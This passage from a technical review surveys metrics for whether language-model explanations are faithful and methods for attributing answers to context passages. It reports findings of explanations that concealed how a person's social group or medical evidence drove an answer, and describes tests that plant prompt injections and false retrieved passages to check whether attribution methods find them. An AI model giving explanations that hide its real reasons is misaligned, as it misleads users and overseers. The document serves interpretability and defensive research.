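They built four tasks this way. In object counting, the model counts, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it is still two if the model is edited to classify the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture. In multi-hop reasoning, the model answers questions that take several steps, such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. One version of the model has the information that Baldwin has three children and the other that he has four, but Eastwood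 has seven in both, so the answer is no either way. The other two tasks are fact-checking, as in the Rihanna example, and analogies.

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava generated the explanations separately instead of having the edited models write them, so that each explanation would clearly state the edited fact. This makes the labels more reliable but the explanations less realistic.

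### CC-SHAP was close to chance

Zaman and Srivastava tested Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table compares CC-SHAP with the filler tokens test, which replaces a chain of thought with dots and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen, then Gemma.

| Task | CC-SHAP, post-hoc | CC-SHAP, chain of thought | Filler tokens, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
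| Fact-checking | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.828 / 0.893 |
| Analogy | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.561 / 0.810 |
| Object counting | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.630 / 0.843 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 0.438 / 0.658 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.682 / 0.585 |

Excluding the analogy task, which has its own problems, CC-SHAP averages 0.53 across the other three tasks. If someone chose the higher-scoring of two explanations of the same answer, one faithful and one not, they would pick the faithful one about 53% of the time. The filler tokens test averages 0.74 on the same three tasks.

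Some of CC-SHAP's results do differ from chance. The multi-hop task has 200 questions, so a random metric would rarely score outside 0.43 to 0.57, and CC-SHAP's 0.658 for Gemma is well above that. Zaman and Srivastava write that only the filler tokens test significantly beat chance on this task, presumably meaning with both models. CC-SHAP also ranks first among the post-hoc metrics, but there were only two. The other, simulatability, measures whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer, and it scored almost exactly 0.5 everywhere.

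The experiment also puts CC-SHAP at a disadvantage. Zaman and Srivastava edited the models mainly by adding the new fact to the prompt. They kept it there when they computed the metrics, but excluded it from the calculations. CC-SHAP's profiles therefore covered the question but not the sentence "Rihanna is a researcher", which makes one explanation faithful and the other unfaithful. The two explanations differ in a single word, and the words of the question probably contribute to both in much the same way. CC-SHAP might do badly here even if it were good at detecting explanations that draw on the wrong part of the input.

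A fairer test would include the added fact among the tokens that CC-SHAP scores, which would also be closer to the case of a model that answers from a supplied document. Still, the result shows that when an explanation states the wrong fact and the right one isn't among the scored tokens, the CC-SHAP score is almost no help in detecting the mistake.

The filler tokens test may have the opposite advantage. In one variant, Zaman and Srivastava replaced each whole explanation with the same three dots, which raised the test's diagnosticity for Qwen on fact-checking from 0.828 to 0.948. Both members of a pair then have the same prompt, so the answer's probability after the replacement is also the same. The higher score therefore goes to the explanation after which the answer was more likely. So the test may do well because a model is more confident of its answer after an explanation that agrees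 with its prompt than after one that contradicts it.

The test also lost its lead when Qwen wrote the explanations itself. Filler tokens then scored between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks, and CC-SHAP scored between 0.420 and 0.562 for post-hoc explanations. Zaman and Srivastava found no statistically significant difference overall between the two kinds of explanation. The explanations Qwen wrote often failed to reflect the edits, which makes their labels less certain. Still, these are the kind of explanations people want to check, and neither metric was reliable on them.

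An early version of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* concluded that all the metrics it tested often did no better than chance. The published version is more positive because the filler tokens test beats chance on every task with both models. That result depends on how the test is scored. Zaman and Srivastava count a rise in the answer's probability after the replacement as evidence against faithfulness, and they note that counting it as evidence for faithfulness would significantly change the results.

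### Editing the prompt and editing the weights

All this assumes that the edits worked. Adding a fact to the prompt, which Zaman and Srivastava call in-context editing, is easy and can be done for any sentence, but the old knowledge remains in the model's weights. A model told that the capital of France is Lyon may still answer as if it were Paris.

The alternative is to change the model's weights. MEMIT, a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, locates the layers that store a fact and modifies them. It can edit thousands of facts at once, but each fact must fit a template with a subject, a relation and an object, and the method's settings need careful tuning for each model. Zaman and Srivastava used MEMIT as a check on Qwen only, and left out the multi-hop task because its facts don't fit the template.

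They checked whether an edit had worked by comparing the perplexity of the two explanations. An edited model should assign a higher probability, and so a lower perplexity, to the explanation that matches its new information. With in-context editing, the matching explanation had the lower perplexity in nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half the analogy pairs.

In the analogy task, a model has to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with Tonga or France. In one version of the model, Paris is the capital of France, so the analogy can be between two capitals. In the other, the capital has been edited to Lyon and Paris is only a city, so the analogy has to be between two cities. Both versions should answer "France". Zaman and Srivastava suspect that the edits failed because they contradict well-known facts, and they call the analogy results from in-context editing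 unreliable.

The low perplexity of the matching explanation isn't strong evidence that an edit worked, either. If the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, a sentence that repeats this will have low perplexity whether or not the model used the fact to answer. The fact-checking task provides a better check, since an unedited model would say that Rihanna is a singer, so an answer of "no" suggests that the edit had an effect. The analogy task lacks this check because the model would choose France even without an edit.

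Failed edits could explain why CC-SHAP scored 0.345 for Qwen on analogies. If Qwen still treated Paris as the capital, the explanation labeled "faithful" would be the unfaithful one, and a good metric would score below 0.5. But MEMIT's edits worked much better on this task, and with them CC-SHAP's diagnosticity for post-hoc explanations fell to 0.130. This means it gave the unfaithful explanation the higher score about 87% of the time.

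The wording of the explanations may be a better reason. Only the version with the altered capital can be used for the comparison, because the explanation about cities is true of both versions. The faithful explanation is therefore always "Paris is a city in France as Athens is a city in Greece", and the unfaithful one always mentions capitals. If the wording gives one of these sentences a higher CC-SHAP score in a particular model, the diagnosticity will be far above or below 0.5 for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. This would explain why CC-SHAP scored 0.345 with Qwen and 0.898 with Gemma. It would also fit the score of 0.516 for explanations that Qwen wrote itself, where the wording varied.

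On fact-checking, MEMIT's edits mostly failed by the perplexity measure, so the near-chance scores of CC-SHAP (0.541) and filler tokens (0.498) are weak evidence about either metric. On object counting, MEMIT's edits were more successful than edits made in the prompt. CC-SHAP scored 0.580 there and filler tokens 0.496, although filler tokens usually scores higher. The ranking of the two metrics can therefore depend on how the experimenter edits the model.

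### A larger study with a different similarity measure

Most studies of CC-SHAP have been small because it takes a long time to compute. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison for over 116,000 explanations, five for each of more than 23,000 answers, in *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations*. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B answered four sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. The study seems to be an earlier version of *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, so the two are not independent evidence.

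To reduce computing time, Admoni and colleagues replaced Shapley values with LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of random changes to the input. They made 500 altered copies of each prompt and measured how the log-probability of the whole answer or explanation changed. LIME took about one minute per example instead of four. They then compared the scores for the answer with those for each explanation, using cosine similarity, as in CC-SHAP, and Spearman correlation.

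The cosine similarity hardly differed between explanations. For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA's commonsense questions, the best of the five explanations averaged 0.087 and the worst 0.077. With Spearman correlation, the averages were 0.318 and 0.051. Admoni and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity, the standard measure, doesn't meaningfully distinguish between explanations and that Spearman correlation does.

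Their finding about cosine similarity casts doubt on CC-SHAP. If replacing one explanation with another changes the score by only 0.01, the score mostly reflects the question and the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank had found something similar when they repeated their runs, and took the stable scores as a good sign. They are a good sign of stability, but a score that stays the same can't show which of two explanations is more faithful. LIME and Shapley values can give different results, though, so CC-SHAP might vary more.

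The case for Spearman correlation is weaker, because random errors also produce a wide range of scores. If the two rankings of a fifty-token prompt were unrelated, their correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the highest and lowest of five such correlations would typically differ by 0.33, which is more than the 0.27 gap on ECQA. Most tokens in a prompt have little effect, so their order may be largely random, but Spearman correlation gives it as much weight as the order of the important tokens. Scoring the same explanation several times would show how much of the gap is noise.

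The score can't all be noise, because Admoni and colleagues trained models to raise it. For each question, they paired the explanations with the highest and lowest Spearman correlations, then used direct preference optimization to make the model more likely to write the higher-scoring one. On new questions, the average correlation for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.182 to 0.202 on ECQA and from 0.120 to 0.150 on a set of easy science questions. These gains are several times the reported margins of error. The training also carried over to other datasets, with similar gains. For the smaller Llama model, most of the gains were too small to be clearly distinguished from zero, and cosine similarity barely changed for either model.

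Admoni and colleagues didn't test the trained models with a separate measure of faithfulness, so we can't tell whether the explanations became more faithful. A model can learn to write explanations that score higher without describing its reasons any better. The paper gives one encouraging example, a question whose answer was Mexico. The original model's worst explanation wrongly mentioned a border with the Mexican state of Chihuahua, while the trained model's worst explanation referred to Colorado's distance from Mexico. But one example is weak evidence about thousands of explanations. Admoni and colleagues also accept that the trained model's explanations are only approximately self-consistent, because training changes the model and the answers came from the original one.

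They also found that correct and incorrect answers got almost the same scores. On ECQA, the average Spearman correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.186 when the model was right and 0.182 when it was wrong. A model can explain truthfully how it arrived at a wrong answer, so this is not a fault in the measure, but it does mean that a high score is no reason to trust the answer.

### Testing what the explanation says

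CC-SHAP measures which tokens led the model to write an explanation, but not what the explanation says about them. Two other methods use the explanation's content. Both change something in the question, measure how much the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what affected the answer.

Noah Siegel and colleagues proposed the correlational counterfactual test in 2024. It improves on the counterfactual edits test, which only counts inserted words that change the answer. The edits test ignores a word that lowers an answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, because the answer stays the same, but counts one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49. A model can also pass the edits test every time by repeating the whole question in its explanation.

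Siegel and colleagues instead measure how far each inserted word shifts the probabilities of all the possible answers. They use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes:

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \left|p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)\right|$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $x'$ the question with the inserted word, and $y$ runs over the possible answers. The test's result is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose that four inserted words have the same effects on three models, whose explanations mention different words:

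| Inserted word | Total variation distance | Model A mentions it | Model B mentions it | Model C mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Word 2 | 0.40 | yes | no | yes |
| Word 3 | 0.10 | no | yes | yes |
| Word 4 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| **Correlation** | | **0.97** | **0.24** | **undefined** |

Model A mentions the words that made a difference and leaves out the others. Model C mentions everything, so it would pass the older test. The new test gives it no credit because its explanations don't show which words mattered. These numbers are invented. A real test needs many more examples, so its result describes a model's explanations in general and can't be used to judge a single one.

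Tests that insert words are also artificial, because readers rarely want to know about the inserted words. Katie Matton and colleagues (2025) instead test concepts already in a question, such as a patient's age or symptoms. A helper model lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one changed or removed. The experimenters then measure how much each change affects the answers, and a helper model judges which concepts the explanations present as influential. Explanations have high causal concept faithfulness if the concepts they present as influential are the ones that affect the answers.

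On questions designed to reveal social bias, Matton and colleagues found explanations that hid how a person's social group influenced the answer. On medical questions, they found misleading claims about which evidence affected the model's decision. CC-SHAP couldn't have identified these claims as misleading. The CC-SHAP score could be high even if a model's answer depended on a person's gender and the explanation never mentioned gender, as long as gender also influenced the explanation's wording.

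In the museum example, Matton and colleagues' method would remove the concerts from the leaflet and check whether the model still answered "nine". If it did, an explanation that gave the concerts as the reason would count against the model's faithfulness, but one that ruled them out would not.

However, the results depend on the helper model, which may overlook a concept, misread an explanation or change more than one thing when it rewrites a question. CC-SHAP doesn't rely on such judgements, but Matton and colleagues' method needs only the model's answers, not its token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models. Causal diagnosticity can't easily show which approach is better, because it requires a metric that can score an explanation supplied from outside. Zaman and Srivastava had to leave out the counterfactual edits test because it makes the model write a new explanation after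 each edit.

Another option is to look inside the model, which Parcalabescu and Frank consider necessary for a real test of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes a metric based on activation patching, which involves copying some of a model's internal values from one run into another and observing how the output changes. The metric doesn't require unnatural prompts with missing or masked words. In models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, explanations tended to score as more faithful after alignment training. This fits the CC-SHAP results for the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, but not those for Falcon.

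### Leaving something out

Most tests that consider an explanation's content count an omission against it. In the biasing features test, for example, a chain of thought fails if it doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) argues that this confuses being incomplete with being unfaithful. A chain of thought can leave out the hint and still describe reasoning that the model used.

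Suppose a model has to choose between two hotels, and the prompt mentions that the user prefers the Astoria. The model recommends the Astoria and writes that it is cheaper and closer to the station. If price and location affected the choice, the explanation is true but incomplete. If the model would have recommended the Astoria regardless of price and location, the explanation is unfaithful. The explanation omits the user's preference in both cases, so a test that only checks whether the preference is mentioned gives the same result for both.

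Every readable explanation leaves something out, so an omission alone is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. But some omissions are misleading. If the user's preference determined the recommendation, a reader who sees only the price and the location will think that the model compared the hotels on their merits. Zaman and Srivastava's argument is therefore strongest when the stated reasons had a large effect of their own. Checking whether they did requires another test, such as changing the price in the prompt or in the chain of thought and measuring whether the recommendation changes.

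CC-SHAP doesn't check what an explanation mentions, so their objection doesn't apply to it directly. In the hotel example, the user's preference might influence both the answer and the chain of thought. The two profiles could then be similar, and the score high, even though the model never mentioned the preference. The high score would be a mistake if that omission makes the explanation unfaithful, but on Zaman and Srivastava's view it could be correct.

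The same distinction also makes low scores hard to interpret. Suppose an answer depends equally on ten tokens. One explanation depends equally on two of them and on no others. Another depends equally on five of the ten and on five tokens that had no effect on the answer.

| Explanation | Share from tokens that affected the answer | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Draws on two of the ten tokens | 100% | 0.45 |
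| Draws on five of the ten tokens and five others | 50% | 0.50 |

The explanation that draws only on relevant tokens gets the lower score because it leaves out more of them. So a short explanation of a decision with many causes can score poorly even if it draws on nothing irrelevant.

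## How can attribution be computed for long contexts and long answers?

CC-SHAP scores tokens far too slowly for long documents. It uses $2p+1$ samples for $p$ input tokens, so a 5,000-token report requires 10,001 model runs for the answer, or nearly three hours at one run per second. The explanation requires another 10,001 runs.

Researchers have made attribution much faster by scoring sentences or passages instead of tokens, or by replacing most or all of the ablations with values from inside the model. Most of these faster methods do not estimate Shapley values of the answer probability, so it matters what each one computes instead.

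### Fitting a simple model to random ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat each sentence of the context as a source. Their method, ContextCite, has four steps:

1. Pick a random subset of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and delete the rest.
2. Run the model on what is left and record the logit of the original answer's probability.
3. Repeat this for a few dozen subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

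In one example, the context has 98 sentences about Antarctica and the method uses only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, because many different sets of weights would fit perfectly. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights. If $g_j$ is the logit in run $j$, and $v_{ji}$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present in that run and 0 otherwise, LASSO chooses the weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

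$$\sum_j \Bigl(g_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because usually only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two, and found that the number was often small even in long contexts. The Antarctica example had two such sentences, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

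A linear model is less accurate when sentences work together. In the museum example, where the answer "7 euros" follows from sentences A and B jointly, the best linear fit without the penalty gives A a weight of 2.47 and B a weight of 1.93. It predicts these probabilities:

| Sentences present | Actual probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.43 |
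| B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The ranking of the two sentences is right, but the model understates how much they need each other.

The weights are not Shapley values either. Without the penalty, and with enough ablations, a sentence's weight is its average effect over all subsets of the other sentences, weighted equally. This matches the Shapley value if sentences interact at most in pairs. But if three sentences raise a probability from 0 to 0.90 only when all three are present, this average gives each of them 0.225 instead of the Shapley value of 0.30, and the scores add up to 0.675 instead of 0.90.

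### Two yardsticks and what they reward

To test ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures that have since become standard. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are deleted together:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without the top } k, Q)$$

The larger the drop, the better the method was at finding sources that the answer depended on.

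The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. The experimenter deletes random sets of sources and records the answer's probability each time. The prediction for each run is the sum of the remaining sources' scores. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the recorded probabilities. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so the LDS doesn't test whether the scores have the right size. In the museum example, the Shapley values (0.45 and 0.35) and the leave-one-out scores (0.70 and 0.60) both get a perfect LDS of 1, although the leave-one-out scores add up to far more than the total effect.

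Both evaluation measures favour methods that use the same kind of ablation as the measure. On the log scale, the largest possible top-1 drop is by definition the largest leave-one-out score, so no method can beat leave-one-out at $k = 1$. The LDS scores predictions about random subsets, which are almost exactly what ContextCite learns to make.

The choice of $k$ can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two sentences state the same fact and a third adds a weak hint:

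| Deleted | Probability of the answer | Log-probability drop (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.90 | 0 |
| one statement of the fact | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| the hint | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| the hint and one statement | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| both statements | 0.05 | 2.89 |

Leave-one-out ranks the hint first and scores higher at $k = 1$ than a method that ranks the two statements first, but the second method scores much higher at $k = 2$. Most people would say the second method found what the answer depended on.

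Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summarization. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, semantic similarity, and two methods based on the model's gradients and attention weights. More ablations, up to 256, could improve it further.

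A fairer test is to plant a cause in the context and check whether the method finds it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the context to take over the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that it can find a single strong cause, but a fact that contributes to an ordinary answer is probably harder to find.

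### Making leave-one-out faster

Even leave-one-out, which needs about one model run per source, takes a lot of compute for long documents. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) kept leave-one-out's definition of a source's importance and looked for ways to calculate it with less compute.

The first shortcut is caching. In most language models, the internal values computed for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If an experimenter deletes the sixtieth sentence, the values for the first fifty-nine stay the same and can be reused. On average, this saves about half of the computation without changing the scores, apart from rounding. The measured speedup was about 1.6 times.

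A second shortcut tests whole paragraphs before single sentences. For a document with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, ordinary leave-one-out takes 101 runs. The hierarchical version first deletes one paragraph at a time, which takes 11 runs, and keeps the two with the largest effects. It then deletes one sentence at a time from a shortened document made of those two paragraphs, which takes 21 runs on a fifth of the text. Together, the two steps take about as much computation as 15 full-length runs. This works if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

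Using a smaller model reduces computation the most. The large model generates the answer, and a small "proxy" model from the same family computes how the probability of that answer changes. For Llama 3.1 70B, the large model's own scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter proxy and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter proxy. Alternatively, the proxy can select only the most promising sources for the large model to score again. When the 8-billion-parameter model selected ten sources, they included 85% of those with unusually high scores.

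Combining these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so finding the sources of an answer takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues also report that AttriBoT matched the large model's leave-one-out scores as well as ContextCite did, with a tiny fraction of the compute. This comparison favours AttriBoT because ContextCite isn't designed to approximate leave-one-out scores. A more independent test used human annotations of the relevant passages in HotpotQA, and the 300-fold speedup lowered average precision by only 10%.

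AttriBoT also has leave-one-out's weakness with repeated facts. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, the hierarchical version may discard both before it scores any sentences. A small proxy may also have learned fewer facts than the large model, so its answers could depend more on the context.

### Searching for the passages that matter

Someone who wants to know which document led to a wrong answer may not need a score for every passage. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches only for the $K$ passages that contributed most.

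Suppose the context has 200 passages and TracLLM keeps the best $K = 5$ groups in each round. It first divides the passages into eight groups of 25 and estimates each group's Shapley value by Monte Carlo sampling, treating the group as one player. It then splits each of the best five groups in half and scores the ten halves. After six rounds, each remaining group is a single passage. With one random order per round, the search takes about 58 model runs, compared with 200 if every passage is a separate player. For $n$ passages, the number of runs grows with $K \log n$ instead of $n$.

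Two further changes improve TracLLM's accuracy but mean that its scores are no longer Shapley values. First, Wang and colleagues average only the largest contributions that a group makes in the sampled orders, for example the top 20%. They do this because a passage such as "Alice is taller than Bob" may contribute a lot only after "Bob is taller than Charlie" is present, and averaging over all orders dilutes this effect. In the museum example, this change would give A 0.70 and B 0.60, the same as leave-one-out, so the scores would no longer add up to the total effect. Second, TracLLM can run the search with several scoring methods and keep each passage's highest score.

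Wang and colleagues prove that the search (with exact Shapley values) finds every responsible passage in two cases, provided $K$ is large enough. In the first, the model gives the answer only when all the responsible passages are present, and in the second, it does so whenever at least one of them is. Many real answers fall between these two cases.

They tested whether the method could find text they had planted. In one test, they inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in documents averaging 11,214 words. In another, they added false passages to a database from which the model retrieved 50 passages per question. The table shows precision, the share of reported passages that were planted, and the time per answer for Llama 3.1 8B, using MuSiQue for the instructions and Natural Questions for the false passages.

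| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Seconds | False passages: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

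Leave-one-out did badly because when one copy of an instruction was deleted, the other copies still worked. TracLLM did best, but only slightly better than a method that gives the model one passage at a time and records the probability of the answer. That simpler method took about a hundredth of the time. It succeeds here because a single planted passage is usually enough to produce the wrong answer. It would fail on the museum question, where neither sentence is enough alone. These results show that TracLLM finds planted text reliably, but they are weak evidence about its advantage when an answer depends on several passages together.

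### Learning from attention

All of these methods need new ablations for every answer. AT2, introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), instead uses ablations done in advance to learn how to interpret the model's attention weights.

When a model computes the next token, its attention heads combine information from earlier tokens, and each head's attention weights determine how much each token counts. A high weight doesn't necessarily mean that the token affected the answer, and averaging the weights over all heads works well for some models and badly for others. Some heads are much more informative than others. In one example, a question about an American football game asked for a player's shortest field goal. One head of Phi-3.5-mini gave high weights to the three relevant distances, while two others attended mainly to seemingly unrelated words.

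AT2 therefore learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score of source $s$ is

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to the source, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the answer's. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry make random ablations for a set of training examples and choose the values that best predict their effects. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients to learn, but only once. After that, the model has already computed everything needed to score a new answer.

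The AT2 paper reports that AT2 performs on par with methods that make many ablations for each answer, and is several times more efficient. The evaluation again used the top-$k$ drop and the LDS. Because AT2 is trained to predict ablation effects, these metrics measure how well it does what it was trained to do. Removing the text that AT2 scored as less important also improved the models' answers on HotpotQA, which is more independent evidence that the scores are useful.

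### Shapley values without the answer probability

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values for tokens in a long context, but for a different value function. It first builds a database that stores each token in the context with a hidden state (a list of numbers that represents the text before the token). To explain a token in the answer, it looks up the entries whose hidden states are most similar to the one for the question and the answer so far.

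These nearest neighbours vote on the next token, and closer ones have more votes. For a set $S$ of context tokens, the value function is 1 if the neighbours in $S$ vote for the token the model wrote and 0 if they vote against it. Because this rule is simple, an existing algorithm can compute the Shapley values exactly in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens, not exponentially.

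TokenShapley measures whether a context token helps a nearest-neighbour search predict the answer. It never runs the language model with part of the context missing, so it doesn't measure whether the answer would have become less likely without that token. A context token can get a positive score only if it is the same as the answer token. This works for copied names and numbers. But in the museum example, "7" doesn't appear in any of the sentences, so neither the half-price rule nor the 14-euro price could get a positive score for "7".

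Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11–23% over other methods on two datasets, and a perfect score on a task that involves looking up values in a list. The method seems well suited to their aim of giving readers evidence for specific words in an answer. It is closer to corroborative than to contributive attribution.

### When the reasoning takes the credit

A long answer makes attribution harder even when computing time isn't a problem. Suppose a model reasons, "A full-price ticket costs 14 euros and members pay half, so the answer is 7 euros." If an experimenter deletes the half-price rule from the context but leaves the reasoning in place, the model will almost certainly still conclude "7 euros". The rule then gets a score near zero, even though the model probably wouldn't have reasoned that way without it.

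ContextCite has this problem when it explains a single statement from a longer response, because it keeps everything the model wrote before that statement. Scoring the reasoning and the answer together avoids the problem, but the scores then also reflect reasoning unrelated to the answer.

Pan, Liu and colleagues measured the effect in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), using Qwen3 8B on a task that involves finding several facts in a long text. They used AttnLRP, which traces a prediction back through the model's layers and divides the credit among all earlier tokens. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. They also checked what fraction of the input tokens known to matter ranked in the top 10% of input tokens by credit. The fraction was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking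 would get about 10%.

One solution is to attribute the answer to the reasoning and then the reasoning to the context. This can take hours if done separately for each reasoning token. FlashTrace (Pan et al., ICML 2026) processes all the reasoning tokens together.

It relies on the fact that a token's internal representation in each layer is a sum of vectors, some of which come from earlier tokens through attention. FlashTrace adds up the representations of all the target tokens to get a vector $Y$, and adds up everything a given source contributed to them to get $Z$. The source's importance is

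$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert Y\rVert_1 - \lVert Y - Z\rVert_1\bigr)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. This is how much smaller the target vector would be without the source's contribution. If $Y$ is (3, −1) and $Z$ is (2, 0), removing $Z$ reduces the size from 4 to 2, so the importance is 2. Since the contributions are summed first, the number of operations doesn't multiply with the length of the target.

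FlashTrace then makes a second pass, or hop. The first hop starts from the answer and gives a share of the credit to every earlier token. In the second, the reasoning tokens become the target, each weighted by the credit it received in the first. These invented numbers show the effect for the museum question, where C is the irrelevant sentence about the museum's opening:

| | A | B | C | Reasoning |
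|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, from the answer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Second hop, from the reasoning | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Combined score | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 | |

The combined score for A is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.20. C ranks first after one hop and last after two. Further hops could distribute the credit still left on the reasoning, but Pan and colleagues found that one extra hop was usually enough.

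FlashTrace outperformed the older methods on variable tracking, where the model follows a chain of assignments through a long text. Its recovery rate was between 51% and 76%, and no other method exceeded 26%. On simpler retrieval tasks, it often did about as well as the best alternative. When the model had to find eight items at once, FlashTrace recovered only 7.5% of the relevant tokens, no better than a random ranking. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes.

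Pan and colleagues acknowledge that FlashTrace measures how much of a source's information reaches the target, not a direct causal effect. They therefore also perturbed high-scoring tokens and measured the effect on the response's probability. On RISE, one such measure (lower is better), FlashTrace scored 0.348 on mathematics problems, barely better than the best older method's 0.354. Its advantage was larger on MoreHopQA, whose questions require several steps (0.128 against 0.146).

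### Following every path back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use a more general approach called CAGE, which works with any method that scores the influence of earlier text on the next piece. They apply the chosen method to every sentence that the model wrote, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The result is a graph with an arrow from each piece of text to the later ones it influenced. Here is an invented graph for the museum question, where each row shows what influenced one step:

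| | A | B | C | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: a full-price ticket costs 14 euros | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | | |
| Step 2: members pay half of that | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | |
| Answer: 7 euros | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Looking only at direct influence, B contributed nothing to the answer. But B also influenced it through step 1 (0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405), and through step 1 and then step 2 (0.45 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.081), so its total is 0.49. The totals for A and C are 0.41 and 0.10. If $M$ is the matrix of all the direct influences, the totals for every piece of text are

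$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = M(I - M)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and each power of $M$ covers paths with one more arrow.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with five methods that count only direct influence, using four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report average improvements of up to 40% with CAGE, and a maximum of 134%. Their measures include how much of the known relevant text a method finds.

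The scores of the prompt's parts always add up to 1, so, like CC-SHAP's ratios, they can't show the total context effect. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero because negative values can cancel out or grow unstable as they pass through the graph, but this also hides text that made the answer less likely.

Multiplying along paths can also credit the wrong text. Suppose a reasoning step is "The museum, which opened in 1974, charges 14 euros." The context sentence about 1974 influenced that step, and the step influenced the answer, so the sentence gets some credit for "7 euros" even though the answer used only the price. Scoring individual tokens should reduce this error but takes much more computation.

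### Dividing a measured change among the tokens

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores prompt tokens by their effect on the probability of the response. The method runs the model twice, once with the original prompt and once with every token being scored replaced by an end-of-text marker. It treats the difference in the response's log-probability as the total effect of those tokens and uses one backward pass through the model to divide it among them. The scores can be negative and always add up to the measured difference.

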